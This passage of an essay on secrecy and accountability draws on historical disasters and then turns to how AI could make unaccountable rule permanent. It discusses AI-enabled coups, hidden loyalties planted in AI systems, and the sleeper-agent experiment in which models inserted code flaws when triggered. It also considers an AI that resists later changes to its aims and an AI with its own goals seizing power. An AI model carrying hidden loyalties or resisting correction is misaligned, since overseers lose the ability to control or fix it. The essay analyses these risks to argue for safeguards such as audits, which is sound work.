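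Something similar could happen with AI if the people who can run the best forecasting models also favour a particular policy and nobody else can check their work. Governments often propose pilot schemes to learn about AI safely. Yicheng's pilot produced a useful result, but the officials responsible for the national policy did not have to act on it.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

Soviet leaders hid their biological weapons from almost everyone. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive programme in November 1969, at about the time the Soviet government decided to establish a large one. The Soviet Union then joined the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, it secretly violated the treaty for more than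 fifteen years. Anyone who admitted an accident in the programme would also have revealed the violation.

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. But two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. In 1992 and 1993 they helped a team investigate the outbreak. Its leader, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had earlier found the official explanation plausible.

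The team worked out where the victims had been just before they fell ill. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. The team concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory. Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In 1992, as president of Russia after the Soviet Union had dissolved, he acknowledged that military researchers had caused the epidemic, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

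Even after the Soviet collapse, the larger part of the biological weapons programme, which the defence ministry ran, remains unknown to outsiders, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the US government spread false hints in the late 1960s that it had a hidden programme. This may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans never really ended their programme.

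A laboratory that makes anthrax vaccine needs much of the same equipment as one that makes anthrax weapons, and AI poses a similar problem for inspectors. They could find a large data centre more easily than a flask of spores, but couldn't tell from the building whether the centre was training a medical model or a cyberweapon. A closed state that signed a treaty on AI might break it undetected for years, since few people would know and those who did would risk prison by speaking out.

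### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, people in the Soviet nuclear industry knew about a dangerous flaw, but the reactor's operators did not. In this reactor, an RBMK, graphite blocks slowed neutrons, which kept the reaction going, while cooling water absorbed some of them. If the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and boiled more water. Operators controlled the reaction by lowering rods that absorbed neutrons, but a length of graphite hung beneath each rod. When an operator lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the power there could briefly rise before it fell.

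Engineers saw this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told other plants that they planned changes, but made none in time, and the operators' instructions did not explain the danger. On 26 April 1986 the Chernobyl crew ran a delayed safety test at very low power with nearly all the rods raised. This broke operating rules, but nobody had properly explained to the crew why those rules mattered. The crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

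The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat about 36 hours later. They announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By 2005, more than 6,000 people who had been children or teenagers in the affected regions had developed thyroid cancer, many of them because they had drunk contaminated milk. Few died of it, but prompt warnings about milk would have prevented many cases.

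Soviet engineers began modifying the remaining RBMK reactors soon after the Chernobyl accident, but the government was slower to correct its explanation of the cause. Its delegation to an international meeting in August 1986 mainly blamed the operators, and a court sent the plant's director to a labour camp the next year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first largely accepted this account, but in 1992 they gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

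AI developers, too, usually know more about their models' failures than the hospitals and power companies that use them. If a developer finds that a model behaves dangerously under rare conditions, the people running it need to know what those conditions are and why they matter. The Chernobyl accident also shows why an emergency stop needs testing under abnormal conditions, when operators are most likely to need it. The reactor's shutdown system worked well enough in normal operation, but not under the conditions of the accident.

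### Nuclear secrecy in democracies

France tested nuclear weapons in Polynesia from 1966 to 1996, and until 1974 it exploded them in the open air. The islanders were French citizens with a vote, but they made up only about one in 500 of France's population, and hardly anyone outside the military and the nuclear agency knew the radiation readings. Fallout from the first test reached the island of Mangareva, and officials did not warn the people living there. Van Buuren writes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that secrecy made it easier to poison thousands of civilians with radiation at test sites like these. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, but it did not pass a compensation law until 2010. In 2021, Sébastien Philippe and Tomas Statius used declassified files to argue that a single test in 1974 might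 have exposed about 110,000 people to enough radiation to qualify for compensation. France's nuclear agency has disputed their estimates.

American voters have also learned of dangers decades late. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer wrote in 1969 that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe, but the public first saw his memo in 2013. The Harvard professor Elaine Scarry counts nine times when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. She says in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* that citizens knew of only the Cuban Missile Crisis at the time and learned of the rest 30 or 40 years later.

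An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The usual justification is that the country must be able to retaliate before incoming missiles destroy its government. Van Buuren examines each step of this argument:

1. Retaliation can't stop missiles that are already in flight. It might protect a large country from further strikes, but a small one may have little left to protect. A 1954 estimate held that ten large hydrogen bombs could effectively destroy Britain.
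2. The threat of retaliation might still prevent an attack, but it doesn't follow that retaliation has to be certain. An enemy who thinks it merely possible may already be too frightened to attack.
3. Retaliation doesn't have to be immediate either, because submarines can survive an attack and fire days or weeks later. India plans for a delayed response, which gives it time to reassemble a government.
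4. The hurry comes partly from wanting an elected leader to give the order before an attack kills him. The alternative is to let military officers decide. Britain's prime minister therefore writes sealed orders for submarine captains to open if the government has been destroyed.

The fourth step produces a paradox. The decision should be democratic, so an elected leader has to make it quickly, which means he makes it alone. A government that accepted a little less certainty about retaliation could let more people share the decision.

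Governments have good reasons to hide bomb designs and the positions of submarines, but those reasons don't apply to old accidents or what the weapons cost. Yet American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public. Secrecy about leaders' intentions is harder to give up. A candidate who would threaten to use nuclear weapons but never use them can't admit this without weakening the threat, so voters can't distinguish her from a candidate who would use them.

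The same distinction applies to AI. A company or government has good reason to protect a powerful model's parameters from theft, as it would a bomb design. It has much less reason to hide safety test results or records of near misses. Some test results could help an attacker, but a developer can usually withhold those details and still report that a test failed.

### Secrecy compared with regime type

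The four autocratic cases involved both an unelected government and a good deal of concealment, so we can't tell from them which did the damage. Accidents in democracies help separate the two. In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for Britain's bombs caught fire at Windscale. The government stopped sales of local milk within days, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full accident report, which wasn't made public until 1988. In March 1979 a reactor at the civilian Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. As at Chernobyl, the operators lacked a crucial warning. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send plants new instructions. But a presidential commission published all this within seven months of the accident.

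| Case | Government | Secrecy | Insiders knew of the problem | Reliable public account | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese famine | Autocracy | Policy public, deaths hidden | 1959 | Early 1980s | 1960–61 |
| One-child policy | Autocracy | Policy public | Late 1970s | By the 2000s | 2016 |
| Sverdlovsk | Autocracy | Very high | 1979 | 1992–94 | Programme officially ended in 1992 |
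| Chernobyl | Autocracy | High | 1983 | 1992 | From 1986 |
| French tests | Democracy | High | 1966 | From 2006 | Underground from 1975, compensation from 2010 |
| Windscale | Democracy | High | 1957 | 1988 | Reactor closed in 1957 |
| Three Mile Island | Democracy | Low | 1977 | 1979 | From 1979 |

Secrecy seems to explain much of how long the public waited for the facts. People waited about 30 and 40 years for the facts about the secret projects in democracies, longer than they waited for those about the Sverdlovsk leak. But the leak might still be secret if the Soviet Union had survived.

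Regime type seems to matter more once the public knows the facts. Everyone in China knew about the one-child policy, and many people suffered under it, but they had no way to remove the officials responsible. In India, by contrast, voters eventually could. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, and over the next two years her government sterilised millions of people, many under heavy pressure. She then called an election, which she expected to win. Voters removed her in March 1977, largely in anger at the sterilisations and other abuses, and the sterilisation campaign collapsed.

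Elections don't guarantee correction, either. Americans have known for decades that their president can order a nuclear launch alone, and they haven't changed that. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a democracy that ran its AI projects as secretly as its bomb projects would lose much of its advantage over an autocracy, because voters can't punish failures they never hear about.

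### Smallpox, in public and in secret

The Soviet Union's work on smallpox is a better comparison than any of these, because the same government worked on the same disease both openly and in secret. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. The Soviet Union then donated well over a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which stayed potent in hot countries without refrigeration. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

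The Soviet Union's unelected leaders proposed the programme to eradicate smallpox, one of the most successful public health programmes in history, and paid for much of it. They did so partly out of self-interest, since the country had eliminated smallpox at home but travellers kept bringing it back. The programme was also unusually easy to check. International laboratories tested the vaccine, and health workers offered rewards to anyone who reported a case. Outside experts searched each country for smallpox before the WHO certified it as free of the disease, so a government could not simply declare success.

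Meanwhile the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon. In 1971 ten people caught the disease in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. A former Soviet official later said that a research ship had sailed too close to a weapons test, though some experts doubt this explanation. Local authorities contained the outbreak within weeks by isolating people and vaccinating tens of thousands. The Soviet government never told the WHO, and most of the world heard about the outbreak only in 2002. Soviet officials were evidently competent in both programmes, but foreigners could not learn from their mistakes in the weapons programme.

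An AI agreement could copy the smallpox campaign's method of having outsiders check every claim of success. However, smallpox was an unusually suitable target because every government wanted it gone and infected people had an obvious rash. Governments competing over AI may want the abilities that an agreement would restrict, and a model may be dangerous without showing any outward signs.

### Venice and the closing of an elite

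Despite these disasters, a closed elite can govern well for a long time, and Venice is a strong example. Its nobles ruled for about 500 years after they closed their ranks to outsiders, until Napoleon conquered the city in 1797. They carefully restrained their leader, the doge. From 1268 a series of lotteries and votes chose the 41 men who elected him, which made it hard for any family to rig the result. In 1355 a council of nobles had the doge Marino Faliero beheaded for plotting to make himself a prince. The nobles also acted to protect the public. In 1423 they founded what was probably the first permanent plague hospital, on an island in the lagoon.

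Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), explain how this elite formed. Early Venetian merchants used a contract called the *colleganza*, in which one partner stayed at home and put up the money while the other sailed with the goods and typically took a quarter of the profit. A poor young man could become rich this way. Trade at first made Venetian politics more open, because newly rich merchants demanded a share of power, and from 1172 a Great Council limited what the doge could do.

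The richest families later used their power to stop others from rising as they had. Between 1297 and 1323 they made membership of the Great Council hereditary, and new laws kept most commoners out of the most profitable trade. Puga and Trefler followed the families of 8,178 council members through this period and found that the *colleganza* declined as the richest families took control. Their analysis of 6,959 later marriages shows how powerful families used alliances to monopolise the galley trade. Inequality became extreme, but Venice remained wealthy for centuries, and its eventual decline also owed much to Atlantic trade routes and wars with the Ottoman Empire.

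Venice fits the selectorate model well, since the nobles could remove a bad doge without losing their own privileges. But such an elite may also police everyone below it. Many leaders of AI companies today rose quickly through outside investment, as many Venetian merchants did before the closure of the Great Council. If these executives gained political power, they might use safety rules to shut out competitors, and it would be hard to tell whether a particular rule protected the public or only the companies already in charge.

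Faliero's plot failed because some of his fellow conspirators talked. A ruler with obedient AI might not need to tell anyone.

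## How AI could make unaccountable rule permanent

Like nearly everyone who has seized or kept control of a state, Faliero needed accomplices. Bad governments have often ended because their accomplices changed sides, refused an order or fought over who would rule next. Others ended through revolt, economic collapse or foreign invasion. AI could make each of these less likely, and a government that was safe from all of them might last indefinitely.

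### How bad governments have ended

War, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. For dictators in general, the greatest danger has come from government insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied how 303 dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left under constitutional rules. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

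These causes often work together. Crowds and recessions are most dangerous to a ruler when they change the minds of the people who work for him. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers East Germany's government had assembled did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Indonesia, a financial crisis led to riots in May 1998, but President Suharto resigned only after fourteen ministers refused to join his new cabinet.

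Economic failure by itself does little to weaken totalitarian rule. In a chapter on totalitarianism for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

Caplan thinks succession was the weak point of these regimes. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming return to private hands in practice. Caplan argues that the new leaders could have continued the old policies but were unwilling to, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

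Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in the great majority of cases. So a dictator's death sometimes improves policy, but it seldom gives the public any power over the next ruler.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI that is better than top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They describe three ways it could help a few people take over a country:

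1. A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
2. The head of an AI project gives its systems a hidden loyalty to one person. Those systems pass the loyalty on to the ones they help build, including some that the army later buys.
3. A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan anyone who might resist.

Coups can already succeed with little force. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most back whichever side they expect to win. A small faction can therefore win if everyone believes it already has. But the new rulers still need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. With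 enough capable AI, he argues, such a government might have replaced the people who stopped cooperating.

For mature democracies, Davidson worries more about an "executive coup", in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, so a president would struggle to get their help with such a coup. Military robots would have that loyalty only if someone built it in, and Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program them to obey the president alone.

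AI could then keep the new ruler in power. Davidson and colleagues note that he could use AI to replace even the supporters who helped him take over. That would leave him with no selectorate and make him safe from the kind of insiders who removed two-thirds of the dictators Svolik studied. Strikes would also matter less, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

Nobody has yet staged a coup this way, and the argument rests on scenarios in which AI is more capable and more widely used than it is today. The best experimental evidence concerns hidden loyalties. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that developers can hide a simple instruction in a model, but a loyalty that persists through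 many generations of AI and takes effect only at the right political moment would be much more complicated.

Armies also tend to buy new technology slowly. Rose Hadshar, Davidson's co-author, agreed in an 80,000 Hours interview but did not find this reassuring. An army that adopts AI slowly for years will have little practice at vetting it, and might then rush to deploy it when a rival does. If one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, it might also be the only tool powerful enough to check that company's products.

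A would-be dictator also takes a risk. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, his coup would make it easier for the AI to take over from him. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it wouldn't help the public if a reckless one went ahead.

### Losing influence without a coup

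Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody breaks the law. She imagines a future United States where elections still happen, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe.

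Hadshar doesn't expect existing institutions to prevent this automatically. In Qureshi's summary of their interview, she says that checks and balances developed over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and that an organisation with a vast AI workforce might get around them.

Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people keep their votes although they produce little. That is true, but they live among workers whose taxes and cooperation the government still needs. Oil states are a rough comparison for a government funded by AI. Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may therefore have escaped the resource curse partly because it depends much less on oil, and not only because it has strong institutions. If lower dependence was the main reason, strong institutions might not protect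 a democracy that got nearly all its revenue from AI.

The evidence on manipulation is more encouraging, because democracies have survived the presence of many bots on social media. Researchers studied seven sets of posts from X, the social network, about major events between 2018 and 2021. They classified about 20% of the accounts as bots on average, and about 43% during the 2020 American election. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites this research and argues that a change in the balance of power between citizens and rulers is a more fundamental danger than better propaganda.

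Hadshar's scenario would be worse in an autocracy. The American voters in her scenario could still elect someone else if they noticed what was happening and found a candidate. People without a real vote rely much more on being able to strike, emigrate or work badly, and with AI, all three would harm the government less.

### Solving the problem of succession

Caplan doubted that better surveillance of the public would make totalitarian states last much longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat came from secret sceptics inside the party, including possible future leaders. Caplan expected brain scans or genetic screening to expose them. He also thought Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in perfect health.

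AI could keep a ruler's aims in force after the ruler is gone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to store detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Written constitutions can't do this because later generations reinterpret them. A trained AI system could record how the founder would judge cases that no written rule covers, and its operators could compare later versions with the original to detect any change in its values.

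Copying makes the record very durable. Suppose that each copy of a stored value has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and that every copy is reset to match the majority at the end of the year. A single copy would last about 100 years on average. With three copies, the record would last about 3,400 years, because at least two copies would have to fail in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.0003. With nine copies, it would last about 80 million years. These figures assume that copies fail independently. A saboteur with access to all nine copies, or a flaw they shared from the start, would defeat the scheme.

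Finnveden and colleagues describe what technology could allow, and don't claim that anyone will do it. The institution would also have to defend itself against every rival, including foreign countries. Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian states. If they stay open, future leaders see that other countries are better off, but if they close themselves off, they stagnate and fall behind. AI might offer a way out, because a closed country with millions of AIs doing research could keep inventing things without foreign ideas.

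Caplan thought a world with no free countries left would also resolve the dilemma. In an early summary on Econlib (2005), he named movement towards world government as the great political danger and anything that solves the succession problem as the great technological one. He put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raise it to 25% if it fell to one. He presented these figures as guesses, and they predate modern AI, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he relied on foreign competition to end bad governments.

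### What the power to remove a ruler is worth

A simple example shows how much harm permanence could do. Suppose rulers serve ten-year terms, and each new ruler is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. Good rulers stay good and stay in office, while bad ones leave after one term. The first term is bad with probability 0.4, the first two are both bad with probability 0.4², and so on, so a century has 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4¹⁰ bad terms on average, or about 0.67. If the first ruler is permanent instead, there is a 40% chance that all ten terms will be bad, for an average of 4.

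In practice, systems for removing rulers make mistakes, and rulers change. The table allows for both. Its middle column describes a state that can remove its rulers.

| Assumptions | Bad terms per century with removal | Bad terms per century with a permanent first ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Good rulers stay good, and only bad ones lose office | 0.67 | 4 |
| A good ruler has a 20% chance of losing office after each term | 1.6 | 4 |
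| A good ruler has a 10% chance of turning bad after each term | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Both of these | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Both, and a bad ruler has a 50% chance of surviving each term | 3.6 | 6.1 |

If good rulers never turn bad, removal lowers the average number of bad terms only when bad rulers lose office more often than good ones. If every ruler left after one term regardless of performance, an average of 4 terms in ten would still be bad, as with a permanent ruler, but the probability that all ten would be bad would fall from 40% to about 0.01%.

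Careful selection could raise the 60%, as a defender of elite rule might answer, but it can't stop good rulers from turning bad later. If they never did, a permanent ruler would need a 93% chance of being good to match the first row. But with a 10% chance of turning bad after each term, even a ruler who was certain to start out good would serve 3.5 bad terms per century on average. That is worse than the fairly error-prone system in the fourth row and about as bad as the much weaker one in the fifth.

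Permanence looks better if a single bad term would be enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe. With a permanent ruler who never declines, the chance of at least one bad term is 40%. It is 72% in the second row, where the state sometimes removes good rulers, because each new ruler may be bad. Frequent changes of leader are therefore a concern if any bad ruler would destroy the world. If bad rulers would mainly oppress people, being unable to remove them is the greater concern.

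### Rivals, disobedient AI and a good order that lasts

Permanence would be harder to achieve if several countries and companies had similar AI. Bostrom suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible for the first country to keep its monopoly long enough. So far developers have stayed fairly close together, with Chinese models usually some months behind the best American ones.

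A lead of a few months matters more when AI progresses faster. At METR's latest estimate of the pace of progress, a six-month lead lets the leader's AI complete tasks about three times as long as its rivals' AI can. If AI research sped up tenfold, six months would bring as much progress as five years at today's pace.

Foreign rivals also protect a country's citizens less than they protect its neighbours. Several autocracies could balance one another abroad while each used AI to make itself secure at home. Caplan takes this possibility from George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight endlessly and their people have no example of a better society. *Extreme power concentration*, a research overview on LessWrong, likewise argues that automation shifts power towards the owners of capital even if many groups have AI.

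Another objection is that AI systems might refuse unlawful orders. If their developers trained them to, they could refuse more reliably than soldiers, since nobody could threaten their families. But a ruler who controlled the training could remove the refusals from the next version. The ruler could also make the orders legal, and an AI trained to refuse only unlawful orders would then follow them.

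A permanent order could also be good. The same methods that preserve a tyrant's aims could preserve a ban on slavery, or a constitution that no future majority could vote away. In the example, a permanent ruler who is good and never declines gives people a better century than any system that occasionally removes good rulers. But a good order may include errors that nobody has recognised yet. If the most enlightened governments of 1800 had made their laws permanent, women might still not have the vote. It would be safer to make the procedures for correcting mistakes permanent and leave most other things open to change.

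### Why democracy might not survive either

The writer Michael Dickens argues in *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* that it hardly matters which kind of country builds superintelligence first. Liberal democracy depends on no one being able to defeat everyone else, and whoever controlled superintelligence could. Dickens imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds it and that the head of the project refuses to give it up. The AI would defeat any troops the president sent, and nobody could enforce a law that Congress passed in response. Democracy would continue only if the person in control allowed it to.

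He sees two ways this might turn out otherwise, and expects neither by default. AI might advance slowly and be widely shared, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. But the best systems need supercomputers, and sharing these systems would also help people misuse them. Alternatively, the AI might protect democracy and refuse orders to end it. It would then have to resist later attempts to change its aims, so its designers could never fix a mistake in those aims. It would also prevent people from adopting a better form of government than democracy, if one exists.

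One reader replied that the government would notice such a project and take control before it was finished, and that Robert Oppenheimer did not take over America with the atomic bomb. The reader added that when Anthropic's AI became good at finding security flaws, the company started a project to fix them instead of robbing banks. Good conduct and government supervision are real protections. But Oppenheimer would have needed aircraft, crews and commanders to use his bomb, and superintelligence might not need them. If the government did take control, whoever ran it would then pose the danger.

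Dickens's conclusion depends on one project getting far enough ahead to defeat everybody else, which nobody has observed. If he is right, the fair comparison is between the rulers each system would have in office when power became permanent. Comparing today's democracies with an autocracy that has superintelligence is unfair, because superintelligence would change the democracies too.

Being able to remove bad rulers would still help before that moment. Under the example's simplest assumptions, a state that removes bad rulers has a 94% chance of having a good one by the third term (1 − 0.4³), compared with 60% for a state that keeps its first ruler. With the mistakes and decline in the table's fourth row, the chances are 78% and 49%. The advantage is worthwhile but no longer enormous, and it might shrink further if the worst leaders were the most eager to make their power permanent.

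Foreigners would have much less reason for confidence in either case. The reader who mentioned Oppenheimer also pointed out that more than 95% of the world's people are not American. If the United States controlled the only superintelligence, it could remain a perfect democracy at home and still rule everyone else without being accountable to them.

### Which safeguards an elite could keep

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, let independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and build security that even senior executives can't bypass. They want several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. Time limits, such as the temporary mandate MacAskill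 and Hadshar propose for an international coalition, are another safeguard.

An elite-led state could write all of these into law. But a ruler's promise is credible only if someone who benefits from it can punish him for breaking it. In a one-party state with collective leadership, that might be the leader's senior colleagues.

Dividing control of military AI is probably the easiest safeguard for such a state to adopt. Many autocrats already split their armed forces to prevent coups. Saudi Arabia, for example, has long kept a National Guard separate from its army. A ruling party could use separate AI suppliers for the army, the police and its own leadership, and require several of these bodies to approve any use of force at home. This would protect the leaders from one another, but it would not protect protesters if the leaders agreed to attack them.

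A leader's colleagues could also enforce rules that put the law above him, as long as he can't change the law alone. For example, they might require a majority of the ruling committee to approve any change to the AI's instructions. In a personal dictatorship, this rule wouldn't constrain the dictator, because the committee would approve whatever he wanted.

Audits are partly in an autocrat's interest. A ruler who buys AI from foreigners or ambitious subordinates has good reason to check it for hidden loyalties. He has much less reason to let outsiders check whether it is loyal to him personally, or to publish what they find. Independent auditors would need protection from arrest, and probably a foreign government or international body willing to penalize him if he expelled them. Small states that import their chips could promise to protect auditors more credibly than China or the United States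 could.

Autocracies have occasionally kept term limits. Mexico's ruling party governed from 1929 to 2000, and every president from 1934 onwards left after a single six-year term. Ambitious politicians in the party had a strong interest in enforcing the rule because each hoped to be the next president. China's constitution limited its president to two terms until March 2018, when the legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi Jinping began his third term in 2023.

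The Chinese vote illustrates that a limit taking effect in ten years depends on the people who can enforce it then. Obedient AI could replace those people in the meantime. Davidson and colleagues think leaders might accept safeguards now because none of them knows who would win a later struggle for power. That reasoning could persuade a committee of roughly equal rivals, but it gives a leader who already dominates his colleagues little reason to agree. Citizens outside the committee would be safer only if they, or an institution that answered to them, also had a say over the AI.
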